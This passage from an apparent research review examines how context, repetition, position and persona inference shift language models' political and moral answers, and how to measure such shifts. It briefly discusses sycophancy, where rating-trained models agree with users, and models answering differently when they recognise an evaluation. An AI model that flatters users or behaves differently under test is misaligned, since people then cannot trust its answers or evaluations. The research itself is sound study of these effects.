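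Moving one piece of evidence while keeping everything else fixed is a cleaner way to measure the effect of position. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places one important item first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten short items, keeping the neutral items the same. It then takes the model's stated belief when the important item comes first and subtracts the average for the other three positions. Having Qwen3 write out its reasoning lowered this difference by 0.49 decibels. On the usual decibel scale for odds, that is a change of about 11% in the odds, or less than 3 percentage points from a starting probability of 50%.

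Much larger effects appear when sources disagree. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models scenarios in which two observers disagree about, for example, who has an object or when an event will take place. Changing the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39.4 points in the other, but moved GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2 points. The effect shrank across three Qwen versions of the same size, from 43.7 to 28.1 to 8.2 points.

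The last of these, Qwen3.8-27B, shows that a model can ignore order and still weigh evidence poorly. It correctly identified the observer with the better record in 99.5% of cases, yet its choices did not change when the researchers swapped the observers' records. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the observer with the better record.

Averaging over orders can hide large effects in opposite directions. In a test with invented products, Liu, Zhou and Wang found that dividing the evidence into four records instead of one raised Qwen3-8B's probability of the favoured answer by 41 percentage points with one order of the text, but lowered it by 50 points with the order reversed. The average was a fall of only 4 points.

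Research on the internal workings of models suggests that the effects of position are hard to remove because position is part of how models retrieve information. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models find a stated fact partly by its place in the order of mention. Moving a fact therefore changes one of the cues used to find it, even though its content is the same. This doesn't by itself favour early or late text.

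If position causes a shift, moving a passage should change its influence even when the surrounding text is neutral and the passage never repeats the answer's wording. Copies spread through a long context should also have more effect than copies placed side by side in the middle, because some of them will be in favoured positions. The experiments above use factual or invented material. The closest test on political answers is the debate study in which the first speaker affected only the early rounds, but the speakers in that study also influenced each other.

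*HugAgent* (2025) asks models to predict people's beliefs from interviews. Longer interviews improved predictions of current beliefs by up to 5.2 points, though not reliably, and hardly affected predictions of how beliefs would change. The study suggests that extra text dilutes the useful parts or draws attention to later, less relevant exchanges, but it did not test these explanations separately.

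### Guessing who is speaking

A language model learns to continue many kinds of text, so its answer depends on what kind of writer or speaker the context suggests. After a conservative book, a conservative answer is a likely continuation, whether or not the book's arguments are good. In an extreme example, D'Avenia and Basile's model began to answer in Donald Trump's voice after reading about him.

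On this account, repetition can be informative about the writer. A tenth copy of "Stricter gun laws reduce deaths" adds no evidence about gun laws, but it suggests that the document comes from a campaigner. A model that estimates what such a writer would say next therefore has a reason to shift its answer. The shift would be an error only if the user wanted the model's own position.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this process with a formula for the log-odds between two possible personas. Each addition to the context changes the log-odds, and the model's behaviour switches once the odds pass even, so the formula can produce a sudden change of behaviour from a gradual build-up of text. Steering, which means changing the model's internal values directly, adds to the same log-odds. Once fitted to a model's behaviour, the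 formula gave estimates of the context needed to bring out a new persona that correlated with the observed amounts at 0.97.

The best test of this explanation is whether a shift spreads to subjects the text never mentions. A book about taxes gives no reason to change a view on abortion, but a model that has inferred a conservative author might change its answers on both. Copying would not change the answer on abortion. The result of Geng and colleagues' masking test is compatible with such an inference but doesn't establish it.

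### Training that rewards agreement

After learning to predict text, chat models usually receive further training on human ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined a set of such ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. After this training, a user's repeated claim may signal which answer the user wants.

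In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested this explanation on political opinions. They gave models short biographies of users with different politics, followed by political questions. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that matched the user's politics. But the tendency was similar in models that had not been trained on human ratings, so such training can't be its only source. The researchers suggest that models learn to expect agreement because people in online conversations often share views. That would make the behavior closer to predicting what the next speaker will say than to a learned tendency to please users.

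A researcher can distinguish learned agreement from copying by attributing the same sentence to the user, to an unnamed document, or to a person the user disagrees with. A model that has learned to agree should move toward the sentence in the first case and away from it in the last, and the gap between these cases should widen after training on ratings. Copying would have about the same effect in all three cases.

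### Weak preferences

A small influence can reverse a model's answer if the model had almost no preference. This fits Huang's finding that bias was largest near a tie. Weak preference explains the size of a shift but not its direction, so something else must determine the direction. It also predicts that the questions most sensitive to the order of the options will be the most sensitive to an irrelevant story or a repeated sentence.

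Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a reason why even a clear preference may behave like a weak one. They compared models' answers with and without a suggested answer from a tool or user. In odds form, their formula is

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{w} \times \text{factor for the suggestion}.$$

A Bayesian reader has $w = 1$. In arithmetic problems, the measured values were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their initial preferences too little weight.

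With $w = 0.5$, the reader from the gun-law example would treat odds of 1 to 4 as 1 to 2, and a single report with a factor of 2 would bring the odds to 1 to 1. If the reader applied the same rule to each new copy, the odds would reach 2 to 1 after two copies and level off at 4 to 1 as more were added. If two reports of equal strength opposed each other, the later one would have twice the influence on the log-odds, because the reader would discount the earlier one along with the initial preference.

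This simple extension reproduces the flattening that Fastowski and Kasneci found, but it can't be the whole explanation. It implies that enough copies will reverse any answer, but Hu and colleagues found answers that a thousand copies did not change. It also implies that later text always has more influence, whereas Fitch found the opposite in a small Gemma model.

Kawada and Kellis also found that a model may adopt a suggested answer even when it can identify that answer as wrong. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer in a separate call still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it appeared as a suggestion. Their evidence comes from mathematics, logic and science, where the correct answer is known. No one has yet measured whether models also give too little weight to their initial positions on moral and political questions.

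## Measuring a shift and comparing models

Testing any of these explanations requires measuring how far an answer moved. The usual measures are the share of answers that flip, the change in an answer's probability, the change on a rating scale, and movement on the Political Compass. Each can show a shift when nothing has influenced the model, or miss one that did occur.

### Counting flipped answers

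Geng and colleagues mostly asked each question before and after the reading and counted the answers that differed. But two answers to the same prompt can also differ by chance. If a model answers "yes" with probability $p$, two of its answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time therefore flips in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs even with no text in between. This is its re-ask baseline, so a flip rate of 18% after a long text would be no evidence that the text had any effect.

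Subtracting the baseline does not fully solve the problem. If a text changes the probability of "yes" from $p$ to $q$, the share of pairs that differ is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. The table applies this formula to three cases.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Flips when re-asked | Flips after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 48% | 42% |

In the last case, the text shifted the model's answers by 30 percentage points, yet the model flipped less often than it would have without the text, because its answers became more consistent. Counting flips in each direction separately avoids this problem. Here, 36% of the pairs change from "no" to "yes" and 6% from "yes" to "no", and the difference equals the 30-point shift.

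Baselines vary widely between models. When Huang sent some prompts again unchanged, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.5% of its answers over four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 1.2% over two weeks, and GPT-5.6-Luna changed 14.4% over three to fourteen days. In the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed a smaller share of its stated opinions, 13.5%, after reading. This comparison shows how large a baseline can be, but not that GPT-5's changes were noise, because the models and questions were different. Luna's average stance on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1, so its flips in the two directions almost cancelled out.

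### Probabilities and ratings

An experimenter can estimate the probability of an answer by repeating the call many times. The change in this probability shows the direction of a shift, which a flip rate does not, but its size depends on the unit. A rise from 50% to 90% is 40 percentage points, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% is less than one. In log-odds, the unit that Armstrong and Fitch used, the first rise is 2.2 and the second is 2.3. When an answer's probability is already near 0% or 100%, an influence on it barely shows in percentage points, but in log-odds a few unusual replies can look like a large effect. If 50 calls all give the same answer, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Reporting the probabilities before and after the shift lets readers see whether they were close to these extremes.

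An experimenter who averages shifts over many questions has to choose whether to keep their signs. If the signs are kept and a text moves half the answers up by 20 points and half down by 20, the average shift is zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but counts random variation as a shift. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and the experimenter makes 50 calls before the text and 50 after it. Even if the text does nothing, the two estimates will differ by about 8 points on average, so the average absolute shift will be about 8 points instead of zero.

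Scoring changes in ratings has a similar fault when the score depends on the first answer. Geng and colleagues counted a move away from the model's starting side of the 0-to-100 scale as positive. If a model with no settled view answers 40 or 60 at random with equal probability, its second answer averages 50 whichever it gives first. That is a move of 10 points toward the other side, so the model scores +10 on average with no exposure. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any score that uses the same noisy answer both to choose a direction and as the starting point.

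Asking the question twice before the exposure removes the fault. The first answer determines which direction counts as positive, and the second is the starting point. For the random model, the starting point and the final answer both average 50, so the score averages zero. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain Grok 4's 37-point move after conservative texts, because it should also have raised the score after progressive texts, which was −0.2. But it could have inflated smaller scores.

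### Movement on the Political Compass

Answers to the Political Compass do not all count equally. According to Debevc and colleagues, changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer moves the social score by 0.47. D'Avenia and Basile saw a shift of about one point to the right after a paragraph on a household object. A shift of that size could come from a single reversed answer or from slight changes in many.

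The heavier weights also make the economic score noisier. For a model that answers at random, Debevc and colleagues calculate a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. Two runs of such a model would typically lie about 2.2 points apart on the first and 1.4 on the second. They separate this kind of noise from the effect of the prompt by splitting the variance of a score $C$ over prompts $s$:

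$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

The first term is the variation in the model's answers to a fixed prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. Averaging over repeated runs of the same prompt reduces the contribution of the first term but not the second, so a precise score from one prompt can still be far from the average over many prompts.

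The measured shift also depends on the model's starting position. A model at −6 has 16 points of room to its right and 4 to its left. Random answers average zero, so if some text made a quarter of this model's answers random, its expected score would be 0.75 × −6 = −4.5, an apparent shift of 1.5 points to the right. A model that started at +6 would appear to shift 1.5 points to the left after the same text. Testing the model from starting positions on both the left and the right, for instance by also giving it a right-wing persona, would distinguish a real pull to the right from a loss of consistency.

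A move toward the centre is also not a move toward public opinion. Debevc and colleagues point out that the test has hardly changed since 2001 and that nothing ties its zero point to the average view in any country.

### A graded scale for moral dilemmas

Saturation can hide a shift on all of these measures. Without a separate estimate of how close each decision was, the experimenter can't distinguish a model that resists an influence from one whose answers are too certain to show it.

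Huang obtained this estimate from ratings. In one version, the model reads a dilemma and rates how morally acceptable a course of action is, from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). Other versions use a scale up to 100, reverse the ends of the scale, ask whether the action is right or should happen, or ask about the alternative action. Huang sent each of the 24 versions as a separate stateless call. The stance, written $\theta$, is the average rating of the rule-breaking action minus the average rating of the alternative, after both are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.4, the stance is +0.3.

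These ratings also depend on the wording of the question, but less than the yes/no answers do. The typical spread between versions ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across models on the scale from −1 to +1, whereas the yes/no contrast reached 0.91. In the median case, random variation between repeated calls accounted for only 9.8% of the differences between versions. Most of the rest came from the wording of the question and the direction of the scale, and hardly any from whether the scale ended at 10 or 100. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more from new versions of the question than from repeating the same one.

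### Separating susceptibility from certainty

With a stance for each dilemma, Huang could fit a curve to the yes/no answers:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}.$$

As before, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of endorsing the rule-breaking course in two opposite forms of the question. The susceptibility $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts the model, in the same units as the stance. The width $s$ describes how abruptly the answer changes as the stance changes. With $m = 0$, the probability rises from 27% to 73% as the stance goes from $-s$ to $+s$. If $s$ is small, even a slight leaning makes the model nearly certain.

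Two models can have the same susceptibility, $m = 0.2$, while one is hesitant ($s = 0.4$) and the other is decisive ($s = 0.05$). The table shows how often each endorses the course in the two forms of the question.

| | Undecided ($\theta = 0$) | Clear view ($\theta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant model | 62% and 38% (gap of 24 points) | 85% and 68% (gap of 17 points) |
| Decisive model | 98% and 2% (gap of 96 points) | Over 99.9% and 99.8% (gap of 0.2 points) |

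When both models have a clear view on a dilemma, the decisive model looks almost free of bias and the hesitant one doesn't, but when both are undecided, the decisive model looks far more biased than the hesitant one. Neither model's susceptibility has changed, so a ranking of the two would depend on which dilemmas were chosen.

The fit gives a different explanation for each of three near-zero results in Huang's study. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on almost every dilemma, so a bias could have shifted its answers on nearly all of them, but its susceptibility to the answer word was only −0.03. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, so a moderate effect is still possible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fitted values ($m = -0.058$, $s = 0.049$) imply a gap of 53 points on a dilemma where it is exactly undecided, although three dilemmas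 are weak evidence for this estimate. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive ($s = 0.03$) that the data provide little information about its susceptibility.

The width $s$ is distinct from temperature. Every model ran at temperature 1, but the fitted widths ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models where Huang could compare the answers with the token probabilities, reasoning roughly halved $s$ without any change in temperature.

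Huang also used the fit for Haiku 4.5, together with the model's ratings of ten new dilemmas, to predict the word and position effects in its yes/no answers, fixing the predictions before reading any of those answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32, but the average from the old dilemmas (−0.33) would have been a closer prediction. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The fit is therefore more useful for spotting saturation than for predicting a model's behavior on a particular question.

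### Forced choices and free text

Another way to avoid the effects of answer format is to let the model write freely. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) argued for this and showed that models could answer the Political Compass differently when a prompt forced them to pick an option than when they could respond in their own words. The models tested are now old, and later studies have examined how to address the problem.

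*Survey Response Generation* compared eight ways of getting closed answers from ten open models simulating respondents to American and German political surveys. The researchers reversed the options and replaced their full text with letters, then measured how well the answers agreed across these changes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, reading the probabilities of the first token scored 0.27, a forced choice from the list of options scored 0.74, and free text that the same model then classified scored 0.76. In models with one to three billion parameters, no method scored above 0.34. The models were answering as simulated respondents, so the scores for their own stated opinions could differ.

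In Huang's free-text method, the model reads the dilemma and both courses of action and states in its own words what it would do. A second model, the judge, records which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice. Judge models from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a choice and the other recorded no clear choice. Swapping the order of the judge's options or relabelling them never reversed a recorded choice.

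The boundary between a choice and a refusal to choose is less certain. Huang checked 120 deliberately difficult replies for whether each had made a choice, and agreed with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78%. If a text makes a model hedge more, one judge could therefore count a change of opinion where the other counts none.

Huang compared free-text results with graded-scale results, dilemma by dilemma, for each of the 21 combinations of model and setting that had free-text data. The median correlation was 0.87. It was also 0.87 between free text and the yes/no answers, after averaging the latter over the opposite forms of the question. A counterbalanced forced choice can therefore rank dilemmas in much the same order as free text. This may not hold for the Political Compass. When Debevc and colleagues used free text there, they got different coordinates, and their classifier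 had to choose among four degrees of agreement instead of two courses of action.

Free-text answers do not remove saturation either. A reply that names one option shows which side the model favors but not how strongly, so a model whose support goes from strong to weak will give the same answer.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models also differ in which questions they answer. Suppose that out of 100 calls, a model supports a law in 40, opposes it in 10 and refuses to answer in 50. After reading a text, the model answers all 100 calls, supporting the law in 55 and opposing it in 45. Among the calls with an answer, support has fallen from 80% to 55%. But the whole fall could come from the 50 former refusals, if 15 became support and 35 became opposition while the other answers stayed the same. Claude Opus 4 behaved somewhat like this in tests by Triedman and Shmatikov, where giving it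 any arguments was enough to stop it declining to discuss gun control.

Refusals can depend on the settings as much as on the question. Sonnet 4.5 always refused to rate Huang's two dilemmas about a vet, and Luna never did. Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 requests made with reasoning off or low, and none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens.

Sometimes the model answers but the experimenter's program fails to read the answer. Haiku 4.5 often put a backslash before its plus and minus signs. A strict program accepted 12% of these replies, and a more tolerant one accepted 97.5%. Unreadable answers can also bias the result. With Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting, the strict program lost more replies on dilemmas where the model's view was weak, which are also the dilemmas where the form of the question has the most influence.

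### Settings, hidden instructions and language

Two models with the same reasoning setting may reason by different amounts. Sonnet 4.6 hardly used its 8,000-token budget, while the median call with the same budget took 639 tokens in Haiku 4.5 and 476 in Sonnet 4.5. When a model does reason, its average bias can shrink because it becomes more decisive. In Haiku 4.5, the average word effect shrank from −0.40 to −0.28 with reasoning. The model had fewer close decisions, but it was no more resistant to the effect when a decision was close. On a dilemma where it is exactly undecided, the fitted curves imply a gap of about 50 points without reasoning and 54 with it.

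The software used to send questions to a model may add its own instructions. Some researchers run experiments through command-line coding programs, which several developers offer, and Huang recorded what these programs send. In its default configuration, Anthropic's program added 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions and descriptions of 30 tools to the question. OpenAI's program added even longer instructions. Both programs added some text even at their minimal settings.

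Whether this matters depends on the model. Haiku 4.5's share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points between an earlier collection through such a program and direct requests, and its yes/no contrast differed by 0.23. GPT-5.5 hardly changed. The collections took place at different times, so the program is not the only possible cause.

A separate comparison shows that the timing of tests can be misleading. Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same model name, through the same program and with reasoning off. Over those seven weeks, a measure of the effect of answer order shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The estimate for order rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found a similar reduction. Over the same period, the model stopped reasoning at its low setting and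 began to refuse the two dilemmas about the vet.

Anthropic says this model name refers to a fixed version whose weights it does not update, but that the software serving the model can change. Huang could not determine which change was responsible. A study that tested one model in June and another in August might mistake such drift for a difference between the models. Resending some of the June prompts in August would reveal the drift, provided the experimenter checks more than one measure.

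The language of the test can also change how models rank. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. They put each statement in a separate call and repeated the test four times. When they compared the English results with the Spanish or French ones, four or five of the ten pairs of models had reversed their order on the left-right or libertarian-authoritarian scale. If the rankings were unrelated, five pairs would reverse on average, so the English ranking was of little use for predicting the others. Some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal scores, where a small change is enough to reverse the order.

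The broad pattern remained when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used different translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording. They also describe a contrary result by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites and found very few differences between five European languages. Weeber and colleagues kept only six of fifteen models after testing their robustness, which may have excluded the models that language would have affected most.

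### What a cross-model table should contain

A table that compares shifts between models should give each model's probability before and after the exposure, the signed difference with an interval, and the difference between two sets of calls with no exposure. It should also give the share of questions on which the model was saturated at the start, and the rates of refusal and unreadable answers before and after the exposure. Finally, it should list the language, the exact model name and settings, the reasoning tokens actually used, any added instructions, and the dates of the calls.

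Huang's data supply many of the background figures for three models, which were tested with reasoning off and given direct requests in English. The study did not measure exposure, so the table has no column for a shift.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed when re-asked | 2.5% | 1.2% | 14.4% |
| Dilemmas close to undecided | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
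| Complete sets of readable yes/no answers | 90.7% | 42.6% | 100% |
| Usable ratings of the vet dilemmas | 192 of 192 | 0 of 240 | 240 of 240 |
| Dates of the calls (2026) | 26–28 July | 9–11 August | 9–21 August |

If some text later changed 14% of each model's answers, that rate would equal Luna's baseline but be almost twelve times Sonnet 4.5's. Because fewer than half of Sonnet's sets were complete, a researcher would also need to check whether the text had changed which of its answers were readable.

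## Designing an experiment that isolates exposure

Adding a passage about gun laws to a prompt makes the prompt longer, may change its tone, and gives the model new arguments and new clues about what the user wants. Any of these could shift the answer, so comparing answers with and without the passage doesn't show which of them did.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The changes after the gender swap could therefore reflect sensitivity to rewording rather than gender bias.

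An experiment on exposure needs a comparison text as well as a re-ask baseline, because the baseline alone can't show whether a text has a larger effect than a paraphrase would. Yang and colleagues edited patient descriptions for two Llama models, for example by removing the patient's gender or adding words like "maybe". In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than resending the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not reliably larger than that of a paraphrase.

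### Rival causes and their controls

| Rival cause | How it could shift the answer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The text contains facts or arguments that bear on the question | Add exact copies and paraphrases, which contain no new arguments |
| Persuasion or implied instruction | The text suggests which answer the user wants or which role to play | Attribute the text to someone other than the user, and also ask about an unrelated issue in separate calls |
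| Length | Any long text may make answers less consistent | Compare texts with the same number of tokens |
| Distance from the question | Text may have more influence in some positions | Rotate the text through all positions |
| Tone | Emotional text may shift answers on any topic | Write both sides and the filler in the same tone |
| Answer format | The model may favor a letter, word or position | Use every order and labelling of the options equally often |
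| The model's own earlier answer | The model may repeat its earlier reply or react against it | Ask one question per call, with no earlier reply |
| Recognition of a test | The model may answer differently when it recognizes an evaluation | Keep the number and style of questions the same in every condition |
| Familiarity from training | The model may have met the statement many times already | Include new statements about invented policies |
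| Model updates | The model or its software may change between calls | Fix the version, mix the conditions over time, and resend some early prompts at the end |

Familiarity from training is a particular problem for political statements. Bouleimen and colleagues chose statements that were not available online, so their models were unlikely to have read them in training. Researchers cannot do the same with gun control, because every model has already read about it many times, and a few more copies of a statement may have little effect. Testing statements about an invented town's parking permit plan would show whether repetition has more effect on an unfamiliar subject.

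Whether the model recognizes a test is harder to keep constant than it appears in the table, because five identical passages look more artificial than one and could make the model treat the prompt as a test. Researchers can address this by presenting the passages as search results, which often contain duplicates. They can also show the model each prompt in a separate call and ask whether it comes from an experiment. If the model answers yes much more often for the repeated passages, recognition could still explain the shift.

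### What the model assumes

A model also makes assumptions about what the prompt leaves out, and the treatment can change these assumptions. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by asking GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and randomly varying the prices of 40 products. When the price was higher, the model assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that a competing product cost more. People in a matching survey bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices.

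Repeated political text could work the same way. If five copies of an argument lead the model to infer that a campaigner is writing, and that inference changes its stated opinion, then the repetition caused the change, but through the inference about the author.

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This brought the predictions closer to real shoppers' choices in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. But the new instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

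Explaining the order to the model did not remove the order effect in a different task. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two items was more similar to a third. It picked the item listed first in 63.8% of cases when they told it that the order was random, and in 65.0% when they told it that they had chosen the order. Either statement reversed Llama 3.1's preference from the first item to the second. Because an explanation of the experiment can itself change the model's answers, researchers should run the experiment both with and without it.

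### One experiment on gun laws

Suppose we want to know whether exposure to an argument changes a model's answer to "Do you support or oppose stricter gun control laws?" The prompt has five slots of about 100 words each before the question. The table shows what fills the slots in each condition, along with invented probabilities that the model answers "support".

| Condition | The five slots | Support |
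|---|---|---|
| No text | Empty | 0.47 |
| Neutral filler | Five passages on unrelated subjects | 0.50 |
| One exposure | One passage in favor of the laws and four of filler | 0.62 |
| Exact copies | The same passage five times | 0.66 |
| Paraphrases | The same argument in five different wordings | 0.67 |
| Distinct arguments | Five different arguments in favor | 0.74 |
| Mirror image | One passage against the laws and four of filler | 0.46 |

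Each effect is the difference between two conditions:

| Effect | Subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of any text | Filler − no text | +0.03 |
| Exposure | One exposure − filler | +0.12 |
| Repetition | Exact copies − one exposure | +0.04 |
| Rewording | Paraphrases − exact copies | +0.01 |
| Information | Distinct arguments − paraphrases | +0.07 |

A researcher who compared only two conditions, five distinct arguments and no text, would have found a shift of 0.27 but could not have determined how much each of these causes contributed to it.

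The exposure estimate from this subtraction still includes the effect of the passage's argument, since the first copy also gives the model new information. To measure exposure without an argument, the researcher can add a passage that mentions the laws but gives no reason for or against them, such as a note that a committee will discuss them on Tuesday.

In the subtraction that measures repetition, extra copies of the passage replace filler, so the length stays the same but more of the text is about guns. A second kind of filler, with neutral facts about gun laws, would show whether the topic alone matters. Position also differs, because five copies fill every slot, including the last one, next to the question, while a single passage is in that slot in only a fifth of the calls. If one passage in the last slot has as much effect as five copies, position could explain the apparent effect of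 repetition.

The subtraction for information could overstate the effect of information if the repeated argument happens to be the weakest of the five. The distinct arguments would then have a larger effect because they are better, not because there are more of them. The researcher should therefore use each argument in turn as the one that is shown once, copied or paraphrased.

The filler needs the same care, because no filler is certain to be neutral, as D'Avenia and Basile's results with everyday objects showed. Using about ten different sets of filler, the number Bouleimen and colleagues used for their feeds, would keep one odd passage from deciding the result. Shaw and colleagues inserted the word "Later" between the irrelevant story and the moral question to make it clearer that the two were unconnected. The same precaution would be sensible here, provided every condition includes the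 word.

Yang and colleagues also found that as the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed roughly doubled on two of their three medical questions. If the comparison text is a reworded version of the treatment, it should therefore change about as many tokens as the treatment does.

Finally, the experiment needs cases where the right result is obvious. Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, so their method could detect a strong effect. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and the smaller model's answers changed little more than they did after a paraphrase. The gun-law experiment could use an explicit instruction to answer "support" as the change that should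 have a strong effect, and a new publication date on the passage as the change that should have none.

### The mirror-image text

In the example, the passage in favor of the laws raised support by 0.12 compared with filler, and the passage against them lowered it by only 0.04. It would be easy to conclude that the model is three times as open to one side as to the other. But the same numbers would appear if both passages pulled equally hard and any passage about guns also made "support" more likely. The calculation separates a directional effect $D$ from a common drift $C$:

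$$D = \frac{p_{\text{pro}} - p_{\text{con}}}{2} = \frac{0.62 - 0.46}{2} = 0.08,$$

$$C = \frac{p_{\text{pro}} + p_{\text{con}}}{2} - p_{\text{filler}} = 0.54 - 0.50 = 0.04.$$

The passage in favor then moves the answer by 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, and the passage against by 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04.

The difference between the two sides is better evidence than either result alone that the model is responding to the arguments, as with the conservative and progressive books that Geng and colleagues used. A preference for one label or a reaction to length would appear in the drift instead. But the drift could also arise because the argument in favor is stronger than the one against, which would produce the same three numbers. Asking half of the time whether the model opposes the laws, as in Huang's approve/oppose pairs, would at least show whether the drift comes from a tendency to answer "yes".

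The two passages should argue opposite sides but otherwise differ as little as possible. If the case for the laws is a moving story and the case against is a list of figures, the directional effect includes the effect of tone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this kind of mistake in a study of culture that simulated Chinese people in Chinese and American people in English. The differences the study found could have come from the culture or the language. Separating them would have required simulating both groups in both languages.

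Yang and colleagues used the same logic to measure a small bias. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They coded a change from male to female as +1 and the reverse as −1, then estimated how this number affected the log-odds of "professor". Changing male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5. But swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other. Counting only changed answers could therefore have made the model look practically unbiased.

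### Crossing the conditions

The design becomes factorial when each feature is combined with every other. The gun-law experiment can present text from either side in four forms (one exposure, copies, paraphrases or distinct arguments), which gives eight conditions. A condition with no text and one with filler bring the total to ten. Testing each condition with two orders of the answer options and two assignments of labels makes 40 versions of each question.

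Testing every combination of prompt features is better than varying one feature at a time because the features can affect each other. Brucks and Toubia tested all 32 combinations of five features, each with two settings. GPT-4 chose the option listed first in 53.6% of cases when the labels were letters, but in 73.4% when they were symbols such as # and %. A researcher who switched to symbols to reduce a preference for the letter B would have succeeded, but would also have made the model much more sensitive to order.

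No single version in their test could be relied on to be unbiased. In the most biased versions, GPT-4 always chose the same one of two randomly generated options. Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions brought that option's share to 50.0%. In a separate check against a rough measure of similarity, averaging made the answers both more accurate and less biased.

The wording of the instruction and the choice of option symbols may matter more than the features researchers usually vary. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models that played different personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of the persona, the instruction, the question and the option symbols. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question. In the gun-law experiment,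 testing several wordings of "Answer with A or B" may therefore be more useful than testing several wordings of the question about gun laws.

Full crossing soon becomes expensive. Five settings of five features make 3,125 versions of every question. A Latin square is a cheaper arrangement in which every passage appears in every position equally often. Four arguments have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough for this purpose:

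| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each argument appears once in each slot, and in this particular square, each argument comes immediately after every other argument exactly once. A Latin square cannot measure every interaction. For example, if argument A works only when B and C have both come before it, these four orders may not show it.

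### Separate calls and random assignment

If an experiment asks for the model's opinion before and after showing it a text in the same conversation, the text may not be the only cause of a change. The model's first answer remains in the context, and Armstrong's experiments showed that one recorded answer can change the next. Repeating the question may also suggest that the user was unhappy with the first reply.

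Separate stateless calls avoid both problems. One set of calls contains the text, another contains the filler, and the shift is the difference between their answers. Gui and Toubia used this method, making an independent call for each question and collecting 50 answers for each combination of product and price.

Stateless calls also let the researcher put every item through every condition and compare the results item by item, so differences in the model's baseline support for each policy don't affect the comparison. Psychologists can't do this with people, who can't unread an argument, so they randomly assign people to conditions and compare groups.

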